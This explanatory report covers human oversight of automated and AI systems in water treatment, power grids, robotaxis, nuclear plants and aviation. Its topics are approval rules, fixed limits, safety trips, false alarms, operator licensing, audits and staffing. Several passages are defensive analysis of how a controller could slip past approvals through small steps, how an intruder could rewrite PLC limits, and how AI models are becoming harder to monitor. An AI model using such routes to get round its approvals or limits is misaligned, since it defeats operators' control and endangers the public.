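| Safety trip | Stops the dosing pump and closes the outlet valve if the residual leaves the range 0.3–3.0 mg/L | Safety engineer |

Suppose heavy rain washes soil into the river, and over half an hour the chlorine that the water uses up rises from 1.2 to 1.8 mg/L. The model raises the dose in small steps, reaches 2.3 mg/L after 15 minutes and asks to go on to 2.6. The operator looks at the river readings, sees that the request makes sense and approves it. If the operator is away from the desk, the dose stays at 2.3 and the residual falls to 0.5, which is lower than intended but still safe. (The example ignores the time that water takes to reach the analyzer.)

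The approval rule has to apply to the total change since the last approval. If it applied to each step separately, the model could go from 2.0 to 3.0 mg/L in ten small steps without human approval.

Suppose instead that the model's chlorine analyzer is dirty and reads 0.2 mg/L when the true residual is 0.8 mg/L. The model raises the dose to 2.3 mg/L and requests a further increase. The operator tests a sample by hand, finds a residual of 1.1 mg/L, refuses the request, and switches to the conventional controller, which does not use that analyzer. If the operator had mistakenly approved the request without checking, the fixed limit would have stopped the dose at 3.0 mg/L and the residual at 1.8 mg/L.

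The trip is for cases in which the other layers have failed. An intruder who rewrote the limits in the PLC could raise the dose to 5.0 mg/L, enough for a residual of 3.8. The trip would stop the pump when the residual passed 3.0, but only if it had its own analyzer and wiring, because the intruder could falsify any reading that passed through the PLC. Sharing the model's analyzer would also have caused a needless shutdown in the previous case, because the dirty analyzer's reading of 0.2 is below the trip's lower limit. The trip is also needed when the residual is too low. On the rainy day, the minimum dose of 1.5 mg/L would leave no residual, so the fixed limits alone could not keep the water safe.

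The waterworks' minimal risk condition is a closed outlet valve. The town then draws on stored water, which gives staff some hours to find the fault.

Separate owners matter because their incentives differ. The process engineer may be under pressure to save chemicals, and should not be able to loosen the trip to avoid interruptions to production.

### Why most alarms can be false

The works might add an AI detector that checks the dosing equipment for faults once a minute. Suppose a fault is present in 1 check in 10,000. The detector catches 99% of faults and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of the checks with no fault. That sounds accurate, but healthy checks are so common that false alarms swamp the real ones:

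1. There are 24 × 60 = 1,440 checks a day.
2. On average 1,440 / 10,000 = 0.144 of them have a fault, or about one a week.
3. The detector catches 99% of those, so there is still about one true alarm a week.
4. Nearly all the other checks are healthy, and 1% of them is about 14 false alarms a day, or 101 a week.

About one alarm in 102 is therefore real. If each one takes ten minutes to investigate, the operators spend more than two hours a day on false alarms, and they will soon stop hurrying. A plant with 50 such detectors would have a false alarm every two minutes.

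The false alarm rate has to fall. A more sensitive detector would barely help, because this one misses a fault only about once in two years. If the detector raised an alarm only after two bad checks in a row, the false alarm rate would drop from 1% to 0.01%, provided the errors were independent. There would then be one false alarm a week, about as many as true ones, but alarms would come a minute later. Errors from a dirty sensor are not independent, however, and would recur on the second check.

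CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives, and warn that alarm errors distract operators and lead to further mistakes. A buyer who does not know how rare the faults are can learn little from a vendor's claim of "99% accuracy".

### Too slow, or only a formality?

Some grid events happen too fast for an operator to approve each countermeasure. In May 2026 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued an alert about data centers and other large computing loads. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) explains that oscillations and large drops in demand had occurred within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses".

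NERC responded with seven required actions on modeling, studies, instruments, commissioning, operations, protection and control. Engineers do most of this work in advance, and NERC did not ask operators to react faster. People still decide how the equipment will respond, but they decide weeks earlier, when they have time to test the decision. The safety engineer likewise sets the chlorine trip in advance, without time pressure.

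The FBI has drawn a similar line in cybersecurity. It recommends automatic containment of AI-driven attacks but human sign-off on payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). An attack can spread while someone looks for the right manager. Speed alone is a poor reason to remove people from decisions that can wait, and a payment can usually wait an hour.

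The other objection is that approval becomes a formality, as research on over-reliance would predict. At the California ISO, 40 hours for 700 requests is about 3.4 minutes each. If managers cut those 40 hours to ten because of the AI's help, each request would get about 51 seconds, and a reviewer would have little choice but to trust the summary.

Grid operators and vendors have several answers. Khuhro's panel recommended showing the evidence behind each recommendation, letting operators override it, and comparing the AI's results with conventional methods. The panel also said that people provide a second line of defense if a model misses a critical event. That is the weakest answer, because reviewers who look mainly at what the AI has flagged will not find what it missed. The ISO could have reviewers examine 20 unflagged requests a night without the AI's help, which would take a little over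 an hour. If 1 in 100 unflagged requests had a problem, they would find one about every five nights.

Another option is to require fewer approvals. In Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, the vendor Xylem Vue proposes that operators define which critical decisions need human validation. Nobody would carefully read all 288 of the chlorine model's daily proposals, but an operator can properly review the one or two that fall outside the approved band. ENEOS went further, using the approval period as a long test and giving the model control within its limits once it passed.

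Utility Dive reported concerns that algorithms could bypass human decisions and cause the failures they are meant to prevent. An Nvidia executive replied that humans will remain in the loop "for now". That is honest but not very reassuring, since it implies that human oversight may end. Owners who plan to remove human approval later should already be building the limits and trips that will replace it.

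A person who can override AI also needs a stop command that works completely. Water Online's article on Charlotte Water argues that the command must reach every pending task. For example, if an AI agent has scheduled a pump to start at 2 a.m. and someone stops the agent at midnight, the pump could still start if the instruction stays in the queue.

### Security staff

In July 2026, intruders knocked out controllers at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to Stanciuc (2026, *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*). Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers had targeted that month (Abdullahi, 2026, *Hackers Target Over 100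 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*). Iran-linked groups are the suspects (Jones, 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*), but the attribution is uncertain.

TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* describes attackers who targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that anyone could reach over the internet, and in some cases changed the passwords. The attacks did not depend on a utility using AI. But the fixed limits on an AI controller would also be in a PLC, so the same intrusion could remove those limits and lock out the engineer who set them.

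Attackers are also using more AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that on December 5, 2026, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. Specialists interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that operational technology (OT) used to be too specialized for most hackers, and that AI is lowering that barrier while also giving defenders new tools. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (Lee, 2026) argues that industry is adopting AI faster than it is learning to monitor its own control networks. Lee's company, Dragos, sells such monitoring, but July's events support the point.

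A utility needs at least three kinds of security work. An operational technology (OT) security engineer keeps the list of equipment, controls who may change it and takes controllers off the internet, which CISA has urged utilities to do as soon as possible. For AI systems, CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise sending data out of the control network to the model, so that the model's connection does not become a permanent way into that network. Analysts watch the network for intruders. Responders decide what to disconnect during an attack, and they need an operator beside them who knows how each disconnection affects the water.

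Staffing one monitoring position around the clock takes about five employees, more than many small water utilities could hire. Those utilities will have to share a monitoring service or buy one. Jones reported growing support for stricter oversight of utilities and for more money to pay for it.

Utilities also need enough people to run the plant by hand. In *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), The IT Nerd cites a SANS Institute survey in which just 15% of those who answered thought their organization could keep running entirely by hand for more than two days. Suppose a utility has ten pumping stations that someone must visit every two hours when the remote controls are down, and each visit takes half an hour, including the drive. The visits add up to five hours of work every two hours, so three people have to be on the road at all times. Six people could manage this for two days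 on 12-hour shifts, but the utility would need about 15 to keep it up for weeks.

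## How are operators qualified, and are there enough of them?

A utility that found 15 people to run its pumping stations by hand would still have to check that they knew how to do it. Who checks this varies by industry. The NRC writes or approves the exams for operators at existing US reactors, while robotaxi companies mostly decide for themselves when a remote assistant is ready to work.

### Four jobs compared

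The table's reactor column follows eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (2026), the federal rules known as Part 55, as they stood in July 2026. Grid system operators balance supply and demand and direct switching on high-voltage lines. NERC certifies them, and their column describes its program as of 2024. The robotaxi column relies on what companies told Senator Markey.

The rules for a ship's remote operator are less settled. STCW, the main international convention on seafarers' training, applies to people serving on board, and the column lists its requirements for a ship's officer. The flag state, the country that registers the ship, has to decide how much of the convention applies to someone doing similar work on land.

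| | Reactor operator | Grid system operator | Ship's officer, as a model for remote operators | Robotaxi remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Employer's training program, with at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, on the plant or a matching simulator | No set degree or experience | Approved training and time at sea | Driver's license and acceptable driving record |
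| Exam | Written exam and operating test | Multiple-choice exam on a computer | Flag state's assessment of competence | Company's own tests; Waymo has one for each type of request |
| Refresher | Operating test every year and a written exam in each training cycle of up to two years | 140 to 200 hours of training every three years, including simulations | Renewal every five years, normally after at least 12 months at sea in that time | Varies; Waymo retrains everyone every six months |
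| Fitness | Medical exam every two years; drug and alcohol testing | No medical exam in NERC's program | Medical exam at least every two years; minimum rest and alcohol limits | Varies; Waymo and Tesla carry out random drug and alcohol tests |

Reactor operators probably face the hardest exam of the four. The written part draws on 14 subjects, from fission to heat transfer, with seven more for senior operators. The operating test includes a walk through the plant and work on a simulator, and assesses how well the applicant works in a control room team. An applicant who fails can reapply after two months. The wait rises to six months after a second failure and two years after any later one.

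A reactor operator's license lasts six years and is valid only at the plant it names. An operator who moves to another company's plant needs a new license, although the NRC may waive the exams for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant. A NERC certificate is valid at any grid company. Waymo's certificates are internal, so they probably have little value elsewhere. Of the three groups, reactor operators are therefore the hardest to replace when a company loses several at once.

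The five-year renewal rule for ship's officers could cause difficulties for remote centers, because an officer who works on land for five years has no time at sea to count toward renewal. STCW lets governments accept equivalent work instead, and they will probably have to decide whether remote operation qualifies. If they decide it does not, centers will need to send their staff back to sea from time to time, which would be expensive but might help them maintain their seamanship.

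Fitness checks vary widely among the robotaxi companies. Waymo tests 45% of its agents at random every three months. If each draw is independent, about 91% of agents get at least one test in a year. Interiano wrote that Aurora tests applicants, and later anyone whom a manager reasonably suspects of being under the influence. May Mobility asks agents before every shift whether they are rested and sober, and a manager then assesses them. Asking takes little effort, but a tired agent who wants the day's pay has a reason to claim to be rested.

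Some of the nuclear rules may soon change. In February, the NRC expected to propose a revision of Part 55 in April, according to its slides *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026). Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that, as of September 1, the proposal was planned for September 14 and the final rule was due by March 31, 2027. The NRC has already merged its test of basic reactor knowledge into each plant's own written exam.

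### Individual and general licenses

Under Part 53, operators at self-reliant plants hold a general license, while those at other plants need individual ones. The licenses differ mainly in who controls the exam. For individual licenses, eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* (2026) requires the company to send each initial exam to the NRC for approval. The NRC either gives the exam or lets the company do so, and reviews the graded papers before it issues a license. Operators then take another exam at least every 24 months, and the company reports the results.

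For general licenses, the NRC approves the company's training and exam programs but not each exam. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (2026), the company writes, gives and grades the exams, but must let an NRC representative attend. The company also proposes how often operators retake them. An operator who fails must stop work until they retrain and pass. The company may waive an exam if its approved program allows this. For individual licenses, the NRC decides whether to waive an exam.

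Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), the NRC can still suspend an individual operator's general license for breaking the rules, endangering the plant or failing a drug test, among other reasons.

Although the exam rules for these operators are lighter, NRC staff consider them equivalent to senior operators because both may direct others at the controls. They should therefore also be tested on handling fuel, although ordinary operators are not.

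One commenter wanted the NRC to drop the separate training rules, including those on simulators, arguing that operators at a self-reliant plant have no safety functions. The NRC refused because it wanted to approve the training, so that licensing conditions would be uniform, and to use periodic exams to check that operators still knew their jobs. Another commenter objected to having to keep operators' exam answers, pointing out that the US Navy does not. The NRC kept the requirement so that its inspectors could audit the exams.

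Lighter oversight makes sense at a self-reliant plant, but a company that is short of operators and grades its own exams has a reason to grade leniently. The stored exam answers are a good safeguard against this if the NRC has enough inspectors to read them.

### Waymo's agents without American licenses

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local driver's licenses. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objected that a license shows a minimum standard of competence, and that a foreign license does not show that its holder knows American road rules. It called the practice an unprecedented safety risk. The only other assistants it found without a U.S. license were a few at Motional who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

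Waymo's answer is that its own training goes well beyond a driving test. McNamara described it as follows:

1. Applicants need five years of clean driving records and must pass a drug test, a criminal background check and tests of color vision and spatial recognition. Overseas agents also need English at level B2, roughly upper intermediate.
2. Trainees attend lectures on what the driving software can do and observe experienced agents.
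3. They practice on recordings of real events, then use the live tools under supervision, before they take the certification tests.
4. Once they are working, team leads coach them every month, using samples of their answers.

Outside contractors help oversee the overseas agents, under Waymo's direct supervision. TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit covered the training, but Waymo has not published its pass marks or the share of trainees who fail. Most of this account comes from Waymo, which has an interest in keeping its overseas centers.

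A driver's license can show that the holder can handle a car, has a driving record an employer can check, and once passed a test on traffic law. Skill at handling a car matters little for someone who never steers. Interiano said Aurora requires a license because of the driving record, and Waymo checks driving records in the Philippines as well.

The best argument for Markey's position is that agents abroad may not know American traffic law. In many countries, for example, drivers don't have to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. But an American license is also weak evidence that an agent knows the relevant law. An agent in Michigan may have passed that state's test 20 years ago and now respond to queries from cars in Texas.

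A better rule would require every agent, wherever they work, to pass a test on the traffic law of each state they serve. Waymo could add the test to the retraining it does every six months. Waymo could also settle much of the dispute by publishing each center's error rates on the same types of request. If agents in the Philippines erred no more often than those in Arizona and Michigan, the objection about licenses would be much weaker.

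### How skills fade

Bainbridge warned that operators who rarely take manual control lose the skill to do it, because they seldom have to recall the steps or correct their own small errors. Later research suggests that some parts of a skill fade faster than others.

In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

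A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that the skill of noticing things can fade within months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had started using AI to help find growths in the colon. Before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

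The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. The drop is still a reason for concern about remote assistance, where an agent's main task is to recognize what is in a picture.

Time on shift is a poor measure of practice, because an operator at a highly automated plant could spend all of it watching. To stay active under Part 55, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months, which is about four and a half hours a week. After a lapse, the operator must work 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant. Part 53 lets each company design its own proficiency program, so a company could require a certain number of manual tasks instead of hours.

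#### Simulators

Simulators let people practice failures that are too rare or dangerous to stage in a real plant, and let an examiner repeat the same failure with every crew. If applicants use a simulator for their practice at the controls, the eCFR requires it to model the plant's most recent fuel load, because a reactor responds differently as its fuel changes.

A faulty simulator can teach operators the wrong response. When a commenter asked the NRC to drop the word "promptly" from the duty to correct simulator errors, the agency refused because it was concerned that operators might repeat such a response in a real emergency. The same problem could affect robotaxi agents. If a company changes how its cars use an agent's answers, practice on old recordings may teach the agent to expect the wrong result.

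#### Scheduled manual operation

Another remedy is to turn the automation off. US airline pilots must make at least three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, and in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. Casner's results suggest that hand flying alone is not enough, because a pilot who steers by hand while following the map display practices the part of the skill that lasts best. Pilots also need to practice without the map, which is safer in a simulator.

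A waterworks could similarly have its operators choose the chlorine dose themselves on one shift a month, with the fixed limits and the safety trip still active. They could start on days when the river is clear, and rehearse heavy rain in a simulation. The plant might use slightly more chlorine on those shifts, but the manager would find out which operators can still set the dose themselves.

Remote assistants get plenty of practice at common requests but little at rare tasks. As of February 2026, for example, the Waymo response team's skill with its 2 mph tool depended entirely on training.

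### Control room staff

In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, cited a projection that utilities would have to replace 8.2% of water operators each year between 2016 and 2026, roughly in line with other occupations. Warnings about a wave of retirements are more dramatic than official figures, and they often come from employers or training companies, which may benefit from public money for recruitment. A small utility with two operators, both near retirement, can still face a serious shortage that doesn't show up in a national average.

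Reactor operators are harder to replace because their training typically takes 18 months to two years. Suppose a plant employs 20 people to fill four licensed positions around the clock and loses 8% of them a year. It needs 1.6 new operators a year, so with two years of training it must have about three people in training at all times, or four if one in five drops out. A plant that waits for a resignation before it hires will be short an operator for two years.

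Automation can reduce the number of people a plant needs, but it doesn't shorten the training of those who remain. Robotaxi companies can find and qualify operators more easily because they can recruit from a very large pool of licensed drivers and train them for a narrower task.

### Safety engineers and industrial security staff

There is no official US figure for the shortage of functional safety engineers. Federal employment statistics do not count them separately from other engineers. Training companies can report how many certificates they have issued, but those figures measure courses sold rather than vacancies.

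The best-known estimate of the shortage of security staff comes from ISC2, an organization that sells cybersecurity certificates. In 2024 it estimated that the world was short of 4.8 million cybersecurity workers. The estimate is based on how many people organizations say they need, which can far exceed the number they are willing to pay for. It also covers the whole field, so it gives little indication of how many people can protect equipment such as a pump controller.

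In March 2024, the Government Accountability Office reported that CISA had four employees and five contractors to hunt for threats and respond to incidents in operational technology. CISA officials said this was too few to deal with significant attacks in several places at once. CISA lost about a third of its total workforce during 2025, before the water system attacks of July 2026, but it is unclear how many people left this team.

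### The regulators' own staff

The NRC has lost staff while preparing for more work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) found a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. In May, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months, including many senior executives and experts, and hired only 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). Crowell was speaking at a hearing on the agency's budget and had an interest in stressing the losses, but GAO's count supports him.

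The White House has proposed further cuts for fiscal year 2027, which FedScoop reported would remove 196 full-time positions, or 7% of the workforce. That implies a current total of about 2,800, so the departures Crowell described amount to roughly 14% of the staff a year. FEDweek reported a turnover rate of 7.4% when the agency was still trying to grow, and a third of its employees were already eligible to retire.

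A 2024 law let the NRC attract and keep people through faster direct hiring, more flexible pay, and bonuses. By July 2026 it had used only the bonuses, paying $335,000 to 18 people for performance. NRC officials told GAO that they first needed to finish a reorganization and work out which skills the agency lacked. The planning tool for identifying those skills has been delayed several times, and the NRC now expects to finish it by the end of December 2026. The agency has lost hundreds of people, many of them experts, and it seems it could have started hiring for the most obvious gaps in the meantime.

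Road safety has a similar problem. The press reported in 2025 that NHTSA had lost more than a quarter of its staff, including some in its small office for automated vehicles, while robotaxi fleets were growing.

Staff cuts do not necessarily make oversight worse, and some of the new rules reduce the work. For example, the NRC no longer has to review every exam at a self-reliant plant. But it still has to approve each company's exam program and judge whether a new design can do without its operators. Those tasks need experienced people, and a new recruit cannot quickly replace an examiner who retired after 30 years.

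## Who audits the system, and how independent must they be?

A regulator with too few examiners must rely more on checks that companies do themselves or pay others to do. People often call all of these checks "audits", but they assess different things, and only some of the people who do them can stop a system from being used.

### Four kinds of check

| Activity | Question | Who does it | When | What they may stop |
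|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Does the system meet its requirements? | Test engineers, usually the developer's own | Before each release and after each repair | A version that fails |
| Functional safety assessment | Is the evidence good enough for the safety claimed? | An independent assessor, meaning a person or body that judges the evidence and did not produce it | At several stages of design, before start-up and after changes | Start-up or release, if the company has agreed to wait for a favorable report |
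| Process audit | Do people follow the procedures, and do the procedures suit the work? | Internal auditors or a certification company | On a schedule, often yearly | The certificate, but not normally the operation |
| Regulatory inspection | Does the company obey the law and its permit? | Government inspectors | Before a permit, at intervals and after incidents | The operation itself |

The safety trip in the chlorine example shows how these roles differ. A test engineer feeds the trip a false reading of 0.2 mg/L and checks whether the pump stops and the outlet valve closes. An assessor asks whether 0.3 mg/L is the right limit and whether the trip has its own analyzer. A process auditor checks that staff ran the test on schedule and that a qualified person signed the record, but could find the records in perfect order even if the limit were wrong. An inspector checks that the waterworks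 meets the legal limits for drinking water.

IEC 61508 calls for several functional safety assessments, which go deeper as the design matures. Companies commonly mistake the assessment for a final audit, according to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), an article by a consultant at a testing company. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* explains that process plants have five stages at which an assessment may take place, and that one must take place before start-up. The assessor confirms that the planned checks took place, that everyone involved was competent and that no safety problem remains open. The assessor then recommends accepting or rejecting the system, but the plant's owner stays responsible for it.

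Regulators may also divide their work. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating area for Waymo on November 21, 2025. Waymo then had to ask the Public Utilities Commission to approve a passenger safety plan updated for that area.

### Degrees of independence

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 ties the assessor's independence to the safety integrity level (SIL).

| SIL | Minimum | Stricter level that may be more appropriate |
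|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | – |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organization |
| 4 | Independent organization | – |

An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work being assessed. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organization has its own management and resources. The stricter level suits companies with little experience of similar designs, and unusually complex or new designs. Most learned components fit that description, so a company that uses one at SIL 2 or 3 should normally choose the stricter level.

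A small company with only one engineering department could find an independent person for a SIL 2 function among its own staff, but for SIL 3 it would need assessors from outside the company. Intertek warns that many companies discover a lack of independence late in a project, when the intended assessors already work in the delivery team.

Other standards are looser. IEC 61511, the version for process plants, does not tie independence to the SIL and is less strict about using assessors from separate departments or organizations, according to ABB, a maker of industrial control equipment. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has its own scale of independence, and even the strictest level allows an assessor from another department of the same company. The third edition of IEC 61508 will also set levels of independence for assurance work.

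An outside assessor is not always independent. Yokogawa offers to assess safety systems of any make, which would include those it sells, so an owner with a Yokogawa system would do better to hire a different assessor.

Any scale of this kind has a weakness, because the developer usually proposes the SIL and a lower SIL also means a less independent assessor. An assessor should therefore check the classification first, since a mistake there weakens every later check.

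### Who may certify the management of AI

IEC 61508 requires assessors to be competent for the particular system but does not specify a license or degree. An assessor of a driverless car's braking needs to understand both the brakes and the software that applies them, and few people know both well. A team can combine these skills if someone considers how the parts interact.

The rules are more detailed for companies that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organization uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements for these systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers that add to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025).

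ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest, audit length, sampling at organizations with several sites, checks after certification and suspension of certificates. BSI, the British standards body, explains in *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) that the standard sets specific competence criteria because the market is new. EVS, Estonia's standards body, mentions in *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) that AI presents unusual challenges in ethics, data quality, risk and transparency.

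Two of the general rules are especially useful for independence. A certifier may not consult on management systems, and the people who did the audit may not decide on the certificate.

This kind of certificate covers how the organization is managed, not whether a product is safe. A waterworks could hold one and still use a model that sets bad chlorine doses.

### How an audit works

Suppose a company runs 400 driverless taxis in one city, with a remote assistance center in another state, and hires outside auditors.

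The auditors and the company agree on which sites, software versions, shifts and contractors the audit covers. A narrow scope is the easiest way to get a clean report. If the scope excludes the contractor that retrieves stranded cars, the audit won't reveal that the contractor has only two crews at night.

Many companies draw their safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and links each to its evidence. The notation makes a missing link easy to see but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is sufficient, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out. In this example, the auditors pick the claim that a stopped car gets an answer within 30 seconds and trace it to a simulation. The diagram is complete, but the simulation dates from when the company had 100 cars, so it may not be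 sufficient evidence for the current fleet.

*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) describes systematic methods for judging the content of a safety case as underdeveloped. It proposes comparing a company's argument with safety cases that experts have reviewed, then grading the evidence. In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favarò and colleagues (2026) start instead with the support for each claim. They describe their method as a starting point that is not conclusive on its own. Favarò works for Waymo, so a company that will face such assessments is helping to design them.

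The auditors choose the records themselves, because the company would tend to pick tidy ones. If 2% of requests for assistance went to agents without the right certificate, a random sample of 150 requests would have about a 5% chance (0.98^150) of missing the problem. Random samples rarely include unusual events, so the auditors also examine the records of every collision and of the busiest hours of the year. They follow at least one incident from the first log entry to the report the regulator received, and compare the facts at each step.

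Auditors interview agents without a manager present and ask them to show what they do when the video freezes. If three agents give three different answers, the written procedure is not in use.

Agents are likely to be more careful while an auditor is watching. Auditors can allow for this by arriving unannounced and comparing error rates on observed shifts with those on other shifts.

The auditors find that 3 of the 150 sampled requests went to agents whose certificates had lapsed. They classify this as a major finding because an unqualified agent could send a car into danger. The company blocks the three agents at once, then finds that its scheduling software updates certificate records only once a week. It changes the software to check them at every login. Two months later, the auditors take a new sample of 150 requests, find no such cases and close the finding. The company should not be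 able to close a finding by itself, because a manager under pressure may accept a promise to fix the problem as proof that it has been fixed.

### Reconstructing one decision

An auditor needs records of both the machine and the human to determine why a car did something. The table applies this to the Austin school bus incident, in which a remote agent wrongly answered "No".

| Log | What it could settle about Austin |
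|---|---|
| Synchronized times from the car, the network and the center | The exact order of events |
| Versions of the software, models, maps and settings | Whether the car had the November correction |
| Sensor recordings | Whether the bus's lights and stop arms were clearly visible |
| Objects detected, with the software's confidence, and the planned action | How sure the software was about the bus |
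| The request's trigger and exact wording | Why the car asked for help when it had already stopped |
| The agent's screen as it appeared, with the delay | What the agent could see |
| The agent's certificates, hours on shift and number of requests waiting | Whether the agent was qualified, tired or hurried |
| The answer and the time it took | How long the agent looked |
| How the software used the answer | Why the car drove on |
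| Every later viewing, copy or change of these records | Who knew what, and whether investigators got the originals |

Companies can easily overlook the need to record what the agent's screen showed. A company that keeps only the car's high-quality video may blame an agent for missing something that wasn't visible in the compressed, delayed picture on the screen. For the chlorine model, the equivalent record would be the river readings on the operator's display at the time of approval.

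The company should keep these records long enough for an investigation and store them where the people they concern cannot alter them. Good logs may not be enough if the system is a frontier AI model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that such models are becoming harder to oversee.

### TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo

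In November 2025, Waymo announced that it was the first autonomous driving company to complete outside audits of its safety case and remote assistance programs. TÜV SÜD carried out the audits over several months. For the safety case program, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the whole process, and interviewed employees to check that practice matched the policies. Their review of the remote assistance program covered training and daily practice and included the site visit described earlier.

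TÜV SÜD had previously reviewed Waymo's program for working with police, firefighters and ambulance crews. According to Waymo, the review included closed-course tests of whether the car recognized an officer's instructions and could handle an active accident scene.

All three programs passed. The auditors measured them mainly against best practices from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC). They also measured the safety case program against ISO 15026-2, an international standard for the structure and contents of safety cases. These were mostly process audits. They confirmed that Waymo has a sound way of building and managing a safety case, but they did not independently establish that the case is correct.

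AVSC's best practices are industry documents. Waymo was one of its ten core members in 2023, along with Aurora, Cruise, Motional and Zoox, AutoVision News reported. AVSC publishes a best practice only when every member agrees (SAE Update, 2024), so any member can block a requirement it would find hard to meet. But few people outside these companies knew enough about remote assistance in 2023 to write a better document.

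AVSC (2025) published its best practice for assessing safety cases on October 14, about a month before Waymo's announcement. Since the audits took several months, TÜV SÜD probably did some of the work before the final text was available.

#### What the audits missed

A month after the announcement, two of the three audited programs had problems on the evening of the San Francisco blackout. Requests for confirmation overwhelmed Waymo's remote agents, and its hotline for first responders was slow to answer.

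TÜV SÜD may still have done its work well. According to the summary in AVSC (2023), the remote assistance best practice covers the assistants' tasks, their training, the events that trigger a request and the data a car may send. The summary does not mention staffing levels or sudden surges in requests. A company can train every assistant well and route every request correctly but still have too few assistants to handle a blackout.

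The best practice also treats remote assistance as not safety-critical, because the car remains responsible for driving safely. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman explained that frequent requests might therefore affect a company's costs but not safety. That reasoning works for one car, which can wait safely for an answer, but much less well for hundreds of cars waiting at once, because they can block an ambulance. The classification was based on the risk to people near the car and omitted this risk to people who need the road.

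A short visit was also unlikely to reveal the problem. A center with three shifts a day has 1,095 shifts a year. If two of those shifts have a serious surge and the auditors observe five shifts, they have a less than 1% chance of seeing a surge.

To test capacity without waiting for a blackout, auditors could have the company send ten times the usual number of recorded requests to a full shift of agents while a separate team handles the real service. They would measure how long answers take, how soon the alert goes off and how long staff need to get the cars off the road. Waymo's new alert for dark traffic signals would be a good one to test this way. The drill would show how many cars the center can support in a blackout, which is more useful to a city than a statement that the program conforms.

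AVSC published a report on terminology for stopped vehicles nine days before the blackout. In August, it released a best practice on assistants' training, qualification and human factors (AVSC, 2026), but work on neither subject can replace a test of capacity.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when the people who check a design work for its maker. The FAA authorizes some manufacturers' employees to confirm on its behalf that a design meets FAA rules. Boeing employees did part of this work on the MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

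A 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing representative had raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. The technical check had worked, since the representative identified the problem more than two years before the first crash. But colleagues with a schedule to keep dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

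Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, so the FAA scrutinized it less closely than it otherwise would have. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation, while federal guidance assumed pilots would respond in four. Boeing was not required to share that result with the FAA and did not do so.

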